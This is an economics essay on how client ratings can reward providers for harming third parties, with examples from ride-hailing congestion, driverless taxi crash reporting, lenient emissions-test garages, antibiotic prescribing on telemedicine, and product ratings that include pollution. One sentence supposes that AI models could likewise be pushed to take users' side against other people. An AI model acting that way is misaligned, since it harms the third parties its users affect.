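There is less evidence on exhaust, but miles driven are a reasonable guide. Ride-hailing cars drive without a passenger between jobs, and Erhardt and colleagues cite estimates that this makes up 20% of ride-hailing miles in San Francisco and about 50% in New York. A three-mile ride therefore takes 3.75 miles of driving in San Francisco and about 6 in New York. Someone who would have driven the three miles in a similar car burns 25% more fuel by calling an Uber in San Francisco, and about twice as much in New York. For someone who would have walked or taken a train already running, nearly all the fuel is extra. Surveys suggest that between 43% and 61% of rides replace walking, cycling or public transport, or would not otherwise have happened.

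Riders don't see the miles drivers cover without passengers, but they benefit from them. The average wait in San Francisco was about three minutes, which is possible only if empty cars are already nearby. A rider who gives five stars for a quick pickup is partly rewarding the company for having those cars close by.

### The delay from one three-mile ride

The San Francisco figures allow a rough estimate of the delay from a single ride. With ride-hailing, vehicles on the studied roads covered an extra 278,576 miles and lost an extra 25,928 hours to delay every weekday, which is 5.58 minutes of delay for each extra mile.

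| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance with the passenger | 3 miles |
| Add empty driving, at 20% of all miles | 3.75 miles |
| Allow for other car trips replaced (× 0.69) | 2.59 miles |
| Multiply by delay per extra mile (× 5.58 minutes) | About 14 minutes |

The extra traffic itself spends about 3 of the 14 minutes in the queue, and everyone else loses about 11 in total. If the ride affects 200 other vehicles, each loses a little over three seconds. The delay is an average over the city and the day, so a ride downtown at 8:30 a.m. causes more and a ride at midnight causes less.

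Even an attentive rider who cares about those 200 drivers as much as she cares about herself can't see most of them, and none of them knows that her ride delayed them by three seconds. She also can't see the miles the car drove before it reached her.

Even if the app printed "11 minutes of delay to others" on a rider's receipt, she would have no good way to include this in her rating, because the driver did nothing wrong. Any other driver on the same route would have caused about the same delay. If every rider took off half a star for it, every driver's score would fall by the same amount, and later riders would have no more reason to choose one driver over another. But a driver with a score of 4.8 would drop to 4.3, and under the 2017 rules Uber would start to remove him.

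The rider adds to congestion when she chooses to call a car instead of taking the bus. Pigou's remedy would work here, because a charge for rides on busy streets at busy times would make her weigh the delay to others before she ordered. She rates the driver only after the ride, too late to affect that choice.

The driver does control where he stops, and dropping her on a smaller main street instead of a major one would free the lane about a minute sooner. But riders prefer to get out close to their destination, according to Savchuk, and drivers who had received a warning stopped closer to the requested spot. When that spot is a door on a crowded street, the driver probably earns a better rating by blocking the lane. The rider saves a short walk (b is positive in the earlier formula), and even if she notices the queue, she has little reason to mark him down for a stop she requested. Nobody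 seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Crash reports for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide the same service as Uber drivers, but US regulators treat crashes involving the two differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The current rule, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

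A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if anyone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. The same deadline applies if any vehicle in the crash struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other person outside a car. Crashes that probably caused more than 1,000 dollars of damage go into a monthly report, as do some that caused less, such as those in which the driverless car hit something.

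The order explicitly covers injuries to people outside the driverless car as well as inside it. A crash between two other vehicles counts if the driverless car contributed, for example by braking suddenly, even if it touched neither. The company must also report allegations it hasn't verified, whether they come from a customer, a news story or a lawsuit. Failure to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

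The current version is looser than the previous one, which required companies to report every crash, however minor, and the most serious ones within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that staff often took several days to follow up, so the one-day deadline was a burden with little benefit.

Because the reports cover a known fleet, researchers can divide crashes by miles driven and compare that rate with human drivers' rate. The latest crash-rate study is by Teoh and colleagues (2026) at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Jang (2026) reports in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that Teoh and colleagues found that cars run by Waymo, the largest US operator, had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report than human drivers in the same areas and years.

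Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which runs through June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, the company uses police crash records and mileage for the same cities, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo cars had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

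Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but it lists the federal report behind each one so that others can check them. Insurance claims are consistent with the figures. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, across 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. These are liability claims, which come from people who say the car harmed them or their property.

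The crash reports also cover trips that no rider could have rated. Jang found that 52% of crashes involving driverless cars happened with no passenger inside. Ratings would miss those crashes even if every rider noticed and cared about every collision.

The empty cars also complicate the comparison, because an empty taxi has no passenger to injure and its injury record therefore looks better. Driverless and human-driven cars differ in the share of their more serious crashes that caused injuries, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to this effect. The pedestrian and cyclist figures are more reliable in this respect, because an empty car can hurt a pedestrian just as badly as a full one.

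Companies write the reports about their own cars, and the wording can favor them. Jang used a language model to read the written accounts and identify which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the account in only 7 of them. In at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the written account omitted the injury. Jang could find these gaps because the order requires companies to fill in separate fields for injuries and damage.

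A car can also endanger or obstruct people without hitting anything. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). In November, NHTSA began to examine whether a Waymo software update had stopped its cars from driving past school buses with their stop signs out. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and says most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the problem would not appear in a crash rate. A passenger might have noticed the violation, but it also saved her time. Regulators need reports from people outside the car to learn about this kind of conduct.

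Crash rates per mile also don't capture the effect of adding miles. Comparing a Waymo with human drivers makes sense if it replaces a human-driven taxi, and pedestrians are then much safer. But if it replaces a bus ride, it should be compared with having one fewer car on the road. The car still takes up space and drives empty between passengers. If its stops affect traffic as Uber's and Lyft's did in San Francisco in 2016, each stop on a major street disrupts the lane for more than two minutes.

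## Emissions tests and antibiotics: clients who gain from the harm

In much of the United States, drivers must have their car's exhaust tested every year or two to keep it registered. The driver is the client, the testing garage is the provider, and the third parties are the people who breathe the exhaust. A rider in a speeding Uber shares some of the danger with people on the street, but when a dirty car passes its test, nearly all of the pollution goes to people other than the driver. In the earlier formula, the client's gain from the harm (b) is the repair bill the driver avoids. The points the client takes off for noticing the harm (k) are probably close to zero, since few people would mark a garage down for passing their car.

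Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 11 states with government-run emissions test centres and 27 that license many private garages and let drivers choose among them. Private garages are supposed to be quicker, cheaper and closer, but the state relies on them to enforce a rule against their own customers.

A garage that wants to help a car pass can warm up the engine first, divert some of the exhaust before it reaches the tailpipe, or quietly test a cleaner car instead, which the trade calls "clean piping".

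### Drivers return to the garage that passed them

The best early evidence on why garages do this comes from California. In the early 1990s, state officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no penalty for failing. The economist Thomas Hubbard compared these results with tests of similar cars at private garages. He concluded that inspectors helped cars pass, which cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. But newer cars tested at dealerships while a warranty covered the repairs failed as often as they should have, so inspectors seem to have helped mainly when the driver would have had to pay for repairs.

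Bribes could explain this, but so could the hope of keeping a customer. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, tested the second explanation using 7,519 cars inspected in Fresno between August and November 1992. The 29 firms that inspected them were all in a commercial strip about three miles long and a mile wide, so a driver could easily try another one nearby. He used vehicle identification numbers to find the same cars in the state's records from two years earlier. Very few had changed owners, so he could see whether a driver went back to the same firm and whether the car had passed there the last time.

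Among drivers who had used one of the 29 firms in 1990, 71.7% of those who passed chose the same firm in 1992, compared with 55.9% of those who failed. After adjusting for prices, the type of firm and the age of the car, Hubbard estimated the chances of returning at 70% after a pass and 54% after a failure, so drivers who passed were about 30% more likely to return. These figures leave out drivers who went outside these 29 firms in 1992, so the true rates of return were somewhat lower. A past failure put drivers off about as much as a $22 price increase, when the average inspection cost about $29.

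A driver might also switch because the failure showed that the car was in bad shape and needed a different kind of mechanic. In that case, drivers who left after failing should have moved to different firms from those who left after passing, and Hubbard found no sign that they did. He also considered whether people who move often drive dirtier cars, but newcomers to Fresno were, if anything, slightly more likely to pass.

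Drivers also avoided firms that failed many other people's cars. Hubbard estimated that an independent garage would lose half its inspections if its failure rate were 24% instead of 16%. This result is less certain than the one on returning customers. When he allowed for the possibility that firms set their prices and failure rates together, the estimated effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, because he had only 29 firms to compare.

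Failing a car also brings in repair work, so a garage has a reason to be too strict. But in New York, an owner who has spent $450 on repairs can get a one-year exemption even if the car still fails. The owner can also take the car to another garage for the retest. A regular customer with a 2006 Jeep might spend over $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, so losing that customer would cost the garage more than it could earn from one failed test.

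All of this evidence, like the later studies from New York and Sweden, is about where drivers take their cars, not how they rate garages. Nobody seems to have compared garages' online reviews with their leniency. But a reputation for leniency can spread without a rating system. In Britain, where private garages carry out the annual roadworthiness test (MOT), 11.9% of motorists in a survey knew of a local garage with such a reputation, according to Garage Wire's *Testing stations passing one in seven vehicles that should fail MOT*. Government checks for 2019–2020 suggested that 13.58% of the vehicles that passed should have failed.

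A star rating might even suit a lenient garage better than gossip. Hubbard notes that very few Californian firms offered a "pass or don't pay" deal, because advertising leniency would have attracted inspectors. A driver who writes "five stars, quick and friendly" recommends the garage to other drivers without revealing its leniency to the regulator.

### More rivals, more passes

If garages pass dirty cars to keep customers, they should do it more when customers have somewhere else to go. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 28 million emissions inspections at 11,423 New York garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. The researchers counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average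 of 1.6.

Each extra garage nearby raised the chance of a pass by 0.089 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age, mileage and area. That change is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so about one failure in 80 became a pass.

Pass rates could rise with the number of garages nearby because garages cluster where people look after their cars, or because garages learn tricks from one another. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as a police department's or an electricity company's. These garages had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby.

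During the test, the inspector plugs a computer into the car and reads any stored fault codes. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which need some driving to complete. New York let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. It's hard to see why better-kept cars or quieter garages would produce that pattern.

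Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at new garages, compared with 0.07 at established ones. Nearly three-quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, and they couldn't attract customers with a low introductory price. The effect didn't appear for luxury cars, perhaps because their owners were less willing to spend time shopping around.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is only about one test in 700. They suggest that the extra pollution could equal that of a million cars, but this assumes that the wrongly passed cars were among the dirtiest 1% on the road. Many may have been borderline. They also acknowledge that the results can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

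The effect also appears in Sweden, even though the country regulates roadworthiness inspections heavily and designed the market to weaken the incentive to break the rules. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million Swedish tests from 2010 to 2015. They found that stations in highly competitive areas were more lenient, even after allowing for the fact that competition doesn't arise at random.

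Leniency also weakens the state's response to pollution. On 1 April 2003, New York tightened its limits on two pollutants. For cars built between 1983 and 1990, for example, the hydrocarbon limit in the longer version of the test fell from 1.2 to 0.8 grams per mile. Pierce and Snyder looked at each car's first completed test in the three months on either side of the change.

| First test result, 1983–1990 cars | Before the change | After the change |
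|---|---|---|
| Clean enough for the new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Passes only under the old limits | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Fails under both | 14.7% | 15.0% |

If cars and inspectors had stayed the same, about 14.5% of these cars would have newly failed. Only 5.9% did, so nearly 60% of the cars at risk of newly failing had moved into the passing range.

Repairs made in advance are an unlikely explanation for the shift, because it happened in the first hours of business on 1 April and repairs would have taken effect gradually. Owners also had little reason to pay for repairs in advance, since a retest after a repair was free, and they did not rush to get older cars tested in March. The rules let inspectors abort a test twice without reporting it, so an inspector who saw that a car was about to fail could easily stop, adjust something and start again. The data aren't enough to identify any single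 fraudulent test, but the overall pattern is difficult to explain without manipulation.

### Why accurate ratings would make this worse

In this invented example, a strict garage and a lenient one on the same street together test 200 cars a year, 80 of them dirty. The strict garage catches every dirty car it tests, while the lenient one passes half of the dirty cars it tests. A repair costs the driver 200 dollars, and a dirty car that stays on the road costs the neighbours 500. The table compares each case with two strict garages.

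| Situation | Dirty cars passed | Drivers save (dollars) | Neighbours lose (dollars) | Net loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers can't tell the garages apart and split evenly | 20 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Accurate ratings send 90% of drivers to the lenient garage | 36 | 7,200 | 18,000 | 10,800 |
| The strict garage becomes lenient to survive | 40 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |

Every rating in this example is honest. If the platform removed fake reviews and persuaded more drivers to leave real ones, drivers would find the lenient garage sooner and the neighbours would lose more. Errors in the ratings protect the neighbours, because they send some drivers to the strict garage.

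California's regulators seem to have understood this. Hubbard mentions that they prevented anyone from publishing firms' failure rates. In most markets that would be an odd way to protect the public, because customers would want to know those rates.

The harm from passing a dirty car depends on whether failing it would have led to lasting repairs. Hubbard found little evidence that the repairs drivers paid for in California had a lasting effect on emissions. Some mechanics apparently made cars clean just for the retest. If failing a car doesn't make it cleaner for long, passing it does less damage than the table suggests, and an honest test mostly wastes the driver's money. Pierce and Snyder still think New York's tests were worth enforcing, because other researchers have linked cleaner air to large reductions in infant deaths.

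Competition doesn't always encourage misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes research on companies more generally, which found that firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that broke the rules went on to do worse in their markets, but the loss was significant only where they faced competition. In theory, competition can either encourage or discourage misconduct. Thanassoulis (2022) shows that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction.

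The two sets of findings are compatible if competition makes firms respond more strongly to whatever their clients reward. Clients who dislike misconduct can leave for a rival, which pushes the firm to behave better. Restaurants with more visible Yelp reviews, for example, committed fewer of the violations that diners could notice. But drivers at an emissions test like the misconduct, so competition lets them leave an honest garage for a rival. The same pressure could affect AI models if users prefer the ones that take their side against other people.

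### Patients give higher scores when they get antibiotics

Doctors face a similar problem, and the evidence about them includes real patient ratings. Most coughs and colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't kill. But bacteria that survive antibiotics can multiply and spread, which makes later infections harder to treat, including in people who never took the drug. The patient is the client, the doctor is the provider, and future patients are the third parties.

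Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic published the best-known study of such ratings in 2018. It covered 8,437 video or phone visits for respiratory infections, with 85 doctors on one US telemedicine service. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 66% of the visits ended with an antibiotic, 15% with another drug and 18% with no prescription. According to Healthcare Dive, 91% of patients who got an antibiotic gave the visit the top rating, compared with 86% of those who got another drug and 72% of those who got no prescription.

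KETR (2018), a Texas public radio station, reported that no other factor was as strongly linked to patients' satisfaction with telemedicine visits as getting an antibiotic prescription. Patients on many telemedicine services choose their doctor partly by rating, and on the service studied they distinguished even among doctors with scores as high as 4.7 stars.

On these figures, a doctor who gives cough medicine instead of an antibiotic loses 5 points, while one who gives only advice loses 19. Patients therefore seem to be largely rewarding doctors for giving any treatment at all. The study did not assign prescriptions at random, so differences between the patients or the doctors could explain part of the gap. Some patients may also have needed the antibiotic, because the visits included infections that bacteria sometimes cause, such as sinusitis.

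*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) avoided that last problem by covering only colds, similar upper respiratory infections and bronchitis, and excluding patients with another condition that might justify an antibiotic. Its 47,695 rated visits took place between May 2021 and April 2022 at Included Health, a telemedicine company that trains its doctors and nurses to avoid unnecessary antibiotics. The average scores below are calculated from the paper's counts of each rating.

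| What the patient received | Five-star ratings | One-star ratings | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 97.7% | 0.1% | 4.97 |
| Another drug | 95.6% | 0.4% | 4.93 |
| No prescription | 92.4% | 2.4% | 4.83 |

Kambam and colleagues question whether differences this small matter, since more than nine in ten patients in every group gave five stars. That depends on how the company uses the scores. The gap of 0.14 stars between an antibiotic and no prescription is about seven times what an Uber driver would lose for being noticeably worse on speed, phone use, acceleration and braking at once. One-star ratings were also about 17 times as common when the patient got no prescription, and a doctor is more likely to remember those than a slightly lower average.

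Patients can also rate doctors on public review sites, but the financial incentive there looks weak. *The Impact of Online Ratings on Patients and Physicians* estimates that one more star on Yelp raises a doctor's number of patients and revenue by about 2% a year. At that rate, a 0.14-star gap would mean a difference of about 0.3%. The incentive is probably stronger on a telemedicine service, where a patient may have no regular doctor and sees the scores side by side.

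Chen (2018), in *User-Generated Physician Ratings*, found that Yelp reviews mostly describe how doctors behave toward patients, but that higher scores also go with better clinical quality on several measures. A patient who picks a doctor with a high score may well get better care, but the score can still reward the doctor for prescriptions that hurt others.

Mark Ashworth and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2016 study in England, where patients rarely choose a doctor by star ratings. They compared the antibiotic prescribing of about 7,800 general practices with the results of a national patient survey. A practice that prescribed 25% fewer antibiotics ranked about three to six percentile points lower on satisfaction with its doctors. Because they compared whole practices, the study can't show that the patients who were refused antibiotics were the unhappy ones.

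### Studies that find little or no penalty

Other researchers have found much less dissatisfaction. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* studied adults with acute coughs in several countries and found that 95% were satisfied with their visit. Patients who got antibiotics were no more satisfied than those who didn't, except among those who had hoped for them. Clinicians were poor at telling which patients were dissatisfied. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to avoid a complaint may therefore often be giving them to someone who would have been content without them.

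Online complaints about not getting antibiotics also seem rare. *What Yelp Effect?* (2021) examined how often patients left a bad review because an urgent care centre hadn't given them the antibiotics they expected. Starting from a list of 8,662 centres, the researchers collected about 482,000 reviews and estimated that only about 1,700 fitted this description. Most unhappy patients complained about waiting times, rude staff or bills.

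This makes it unlikely that antibiotics explain much of a clinic's overall rating. It doesn't rule out an effect on individual scores, because a disappointed patient can give three stars without mentioning the prescription. Reviews also cover visits for broken wrists and cut fingers, where patients didn't expect antibiotics. And if doctors already prescribe antibiotics to avoid bad reviews, few patients will have reason to complain about being refused them.

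### The people who pay for resistance

In 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 30% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions, or about 47 million a year, were unnecessary, according to Healthcare Dive. In 2024, the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project published the largest study of the worldwide damage from resistance in *The Lancet*. The project estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and that resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million. If trends continued, resistance would directly cause 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050.

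Only part of this comes from prescriptions for coughs and colds. Hospitals and farms also use large amounts of antibiotics, and many of the deaths are in countries where people struggle to get the right drug at all. But each unnecessary course adds a little to the problem, and nobody can trace a death in 2040 to a particular prescription. The people who will be harmed can't leave reviews now because they don't yet know it will happen to them.

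Patients bear some of the harm themselves. Michigan Medicine's *Hospital-affiliated doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics through telehealth than third-party physicians* points out that antibiotics can cause stomach trouble and allergic reactions. They also don't cure viral infections, so a patient who takes them for one gains mostly the belief that they will help and the reassurance of being taken seriously. Unlike a driver who escapes a repair bill, a patient with a cold is usually no better off. A doctor who explains this well can remove the patient's reason for wanting the drug, an option that garages don't have.

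### When an explanation can replace the prescription

When they joined, Included Health's clinicians took a webinar that used role-play to show good ways of talking to patients. They prescribed antibiotics in 14.8% of the rated visits. Kambam and colleagues calculate that the clinicians' prescribing rate was almost 75% lower for upper respiratory infections, and 50% lower for bronchitis, than published rates for telemedicine. Their ratings were still higher than those in earlier studies. The company had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may not fully explain these results. The clinicians also often prescribed something else, such as a nasal spray or a cough suppressant.

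Explanations take time, which may be why doctors skip them. I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018) found that, across 13,438 telemedicine visits, doctors spent longer with patients when they prescribed a drug other than an antibiotic than when they prescribed an antibiotic or nothing. In a study of children, longer visits went with more five-star ratings only when the doctor had not prescribed an antibiotic. Kambam and colleagues didn't find this pattern in adults, who liked longer visits about equally whatever they received. Paediatricians on the service in the children's study prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors, yet were more likely to get five stars, CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports. Perhaps parents trust a children's specialist who tells them to wait.

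*Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, a review of attempts to cut prescribing, includes one trial in which 76.3% of patients in the intervention group were at least very satisfied, compared with 63.2% in the comparison group. According to a separate review, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, information and reassurance are associated with high satisfaction, but practices that prescribe cautiously may have to accept some loss of satisfaction.

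A compromise is to write the prescription but ask the patient to wait a few days before using it. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* compares this with an immediate prescription in three trials. Satisfaction with the delay was about the same in two trials (96% against 94%, and 93% against 96%) but clearly lower in the third (77% against 91%). Many patients, though not all, accept a delay happily.

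A doctor who explains well can therefore prescribe responsibly and keep a high rating. But on a service that pays by the visit, a doctor who spends two minutes writing an antibiotic prescription can get as high a rating as one who spends ten minutes explaining why it wouldn't help, and can earn more by seeing more patients.

### Changing who chooses and pays the provider

An explanation won't make a driver want to fail an emissions test, so a more promising remedy for harms like this is to stop the client from choosing or paying the provider. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

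Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the next year if it disliked the results. The auditors reported that 7% of readings for particles in smoke exceeded the legal limit, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that the true share was 59%. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

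The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers visited some factories soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

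Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as within the limits when it wasn't. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. This evidence is stronger than that from any of the garage studies, because the factories in the new system were chosen at random. The experiment also shows that honest reports can reduce harm, at least where a regulator is ready to punish serious violations. But it tested several changes together, so it can't show how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the bonus.

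New York's fleet garages are a rough parallel. They had no outside customers to please, and nearby competition didn't make them more lenient. A state could go further by assigning each driver to a garage and paying the fee from a common fund. Drivers could still rate the waiting room and staff, and the state could use those ratings to deal with rude or slow garages, as long as garages didn't lose work because of low ratings for failed tests. But drivers could no longer choose the closest or quickest garage, and that convenience was one reason for using private garages.

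California still lets drivers choose their station, but it has added a score that doesn't depend on their opinions. Its STAR programme compares each station's results with those for similar vehicles across the state, as the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Best practices for improving STAR scores* explains. It also calculates a "follow-up pass rate", based on how the cars a station has certified do at their next inspection. A station that passes dirty cars may please their owners, but its score will fall if those cars fail somewhere else two years later. The measure would miss cars that go to a lenient station each time, unless the state adjusts for that.

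In medicine, the employer may matter in a similar way. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) compared virtual visits by 27,686 children with respiratory infections. Children seen by their usual kind of primary care practice were less likely to get antibiotics than those seen by a commercial telemedicine company. Michigan Medicine describes a study of just over 250 visits by employees of a large academic health system, in which the system's own doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics than doctors from an outside contractor. Commercial services may have more reason to please a patient who might never return. But a practice that knows the child can also judge the illness better, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the incentive.

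### Letters that compare doctors with their peers

Another approach is to leave the patient's choice alone but show doctors that someone else is watching what they prescribe. In 2014, England's chief medical officer wrote to doctors in practices that were among the top 20% of antibiotic prescribers in their area, telling them that 80% of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics and suggesting some alternatives. In a trial reported in *The Lancet* in 2016, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues randomly assigned 1,581 such practices either to get the letter at once or not. Over the next six months, the practices that got the letter prescribed about 127 antibiotic items per 1,000 people, against 131 in the others. This 3.3% reduction amounted to about 73,000 fewer prescriptions, and the letters cost little more than the postage.

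If the relationship in Ashworth's figures were causal, cutting antibiotic prescribing by 3.3% would lower a practice's patient satisfaction by less than one percentile point. A doctor would hardly notice a drop that small but would find it hard to ignore a letter from the chief medical officer.

More frequent and specific comparisons may have a larger effect. In a US trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, clinicians received monthly emails telling them whether they were among the "top performers" with the fewest inappropriate prescriptions for respiratory infections. Their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 19.9% to 3.7%. The rate also fell among clinicians who got no such feedback, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because they knew researchers were watching them. After adjustment, the emails accounted for a drop of about 5 percentage points.

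Letters don't work everywhere. Lars Hemkens and colleagues ran a trial with 2,900 Swiss doctors who prescribed many antibiotics, and sent half of them personal feedback every three months for two years. Overall, the doctors who got feedback prescribed no fewer antibiotics than those who didn't. One reason may be that the letters came from researchers and carried no threat of follow-up. Swiss doctors also started from one of the lowest prescribing rates in Europe, so they had less room to improve.

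## Product ratings that include pollution: a market experiment

A shopper can see a cotton shirt's colour before buying it and find out after a few washes whether it shrinks, but even ten years of wearing it won't reveal whether the dye works emptied its vats into a river. Economists call this a credence attribute, a feature that the buyer can't check even after using the product. Here the buyer is the client, the producer is the provider, and the people who live along the river are the third parties. Unlike a driver who needs to pass an emissions test, the shopper has little to gain from the harm. Dirty dyeing may have lowered the price by a few cents, and she might have paid the extra if she had known about the pollution.

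De Haan and Knutsen (2023), in *Product Ratings and Externalities*, propose including pollution in the main rating, so that even shoppers who don't care about pollution avoid the producers who cause it.

### What hotel guests write about the environment

Hotel reviews suggest how little buyers' own reviews could contribute to such a rating. Mariani and Borghi (2020), in *Environmental discourse in hotel online reviews*, searched 5.7 million English-language reviews from eight American and European cities for 451 environmental terms. In 2017 and 2018, 54% of Tripadvisor reviews and 25% of Booking.com reviews contained at least one. But these terms made up only about 1% of the text, or one word in a 100-word review. The share of Tripadvisor reviews with such a term had also fallen from a peak of 68% in 2008.

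*Do consumers care about CSR in their online reviews?* (D'Acunto, Tuan and colleagues) applied the same list, and a list of social terms such as "charity", to 487,100 Tripadvisor reviews from six European cities. The two kinds of terms together rose from 1.55% of the text in 2006 to 1.76% in 2016, and the environmental ones were the smaller part. They were more common in reviews with high scores. The paper quotes enthusiastic reviews that praise organic breakfasts, a mattress made of coconut fibre and a lobby wall covered in moss. Guests could experience all of these directly, but they can't see where a hotel's waste water goes.

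Guests who care about the environment might choose a green hotel and then see no need to mention it in a review, so their silence doesn't prove they don't care. But later guests still learn almost nothing about harm outside the hotel from the reviews.

### Labels and the buyers who care about them

Ecolabels are supposed to fill this gap. An outside body inspects the dye works, and if it passes, the producer can print a mark on the shirt. De Haan and Knutsen see two problems. First, there are so many labels that a dirty producer can display its own green label and look much like a clean one. Second, even a clear, honest label affects only buyers who care about what it certifies, not those who just want a cheap shirt that doesn't shrink.

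Better design may help with the first problem, though a buyer who doesn't care about the river can still ignore a well-designed label. Torma (2023), in *Can a meta sustainability label facilitate more sustainable consumer choices*, tested new labels on 518 people in the United States and 520 in Germany. In the United States, a common design based on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals worked better than traditional labels, but adding a "meta" label on top weakened the effect. In Germany, both changes helped, but only with some groups of buyers.

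The number of buyers who care about harm to third parties seems to vary a lot between places. In *Do markets erode social responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm third parties, or spend more to reduce the harm. Many Swiss buyers and firms kept choosing the less harmful product despite its higher price. In an interview with the University of Zurich, Bartling put the less harmful product's market share at around 50% in Switzerland but only 15% to 20% in China. Yet Chinese and Swiss participants showed about the same concern for others outside the market. In both countries, people showed less concern as buyers than when they made a comparable choice on their own.

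Concern can also change. In later experiments by Bartling and colleagues, trade in fair products rose in both countries after participants discussed the issue, according to idw, a science news service. It did not rise when participants could avoid the discussion, as most shoppers can.

### A producer with two investments

In de Haan and Knutsen's model, a producer meets a new buyer each round. The producer decides whether to pay for good quality and whether to pay to avoid harm. The buyer can't see either decision but sees ratings based on earlier rounds. The buyer then either buys one unit at a fixed price or buys nothing.

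In their later experiment, for example, a good product is worth 100 points to the buyer and a bad one nothing. The price is 60 points. Good quality costs the producer 15 points a round, and avoiding harm costs 10. Failing to avoid harm costs everyone together more than 10 points, so society would be better off if the producer always avoided it.

Regular buyers care only about quality. Green buyers also dislike buying from a polluter, enough to refuse even a good product at 60 points. One producer's pollution harms each buyer too little to affect the decision, so the green buyers act on principle.

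The main producer is strategic, meaning that it does whatever earns the most in the long run. Buyers think they may instead be dealing with one of four types of producer that never change their behaviour. One always invests in both quality and avoiding harm, one invests only in quality, one invests only in avoiding harm, and one invests in neither. These four types determine what buyers infer from a bad record.

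A rating is the average of all past reports on a producer. Clients could supply the reports on quality, but a government agency or other organisation would have to supply those on harm. Good conduct always gets a good report, but bad conduct sometimes does too, so a single bad report proves that the producer cut corners.

De Haan and Knutsen compare two ways of showing this record to buyers. Separate ratings give one score for quality and another for harm, while a combined rating gives only the average of the two. The researchers then ask when a strategic producer would make both investments in every round.

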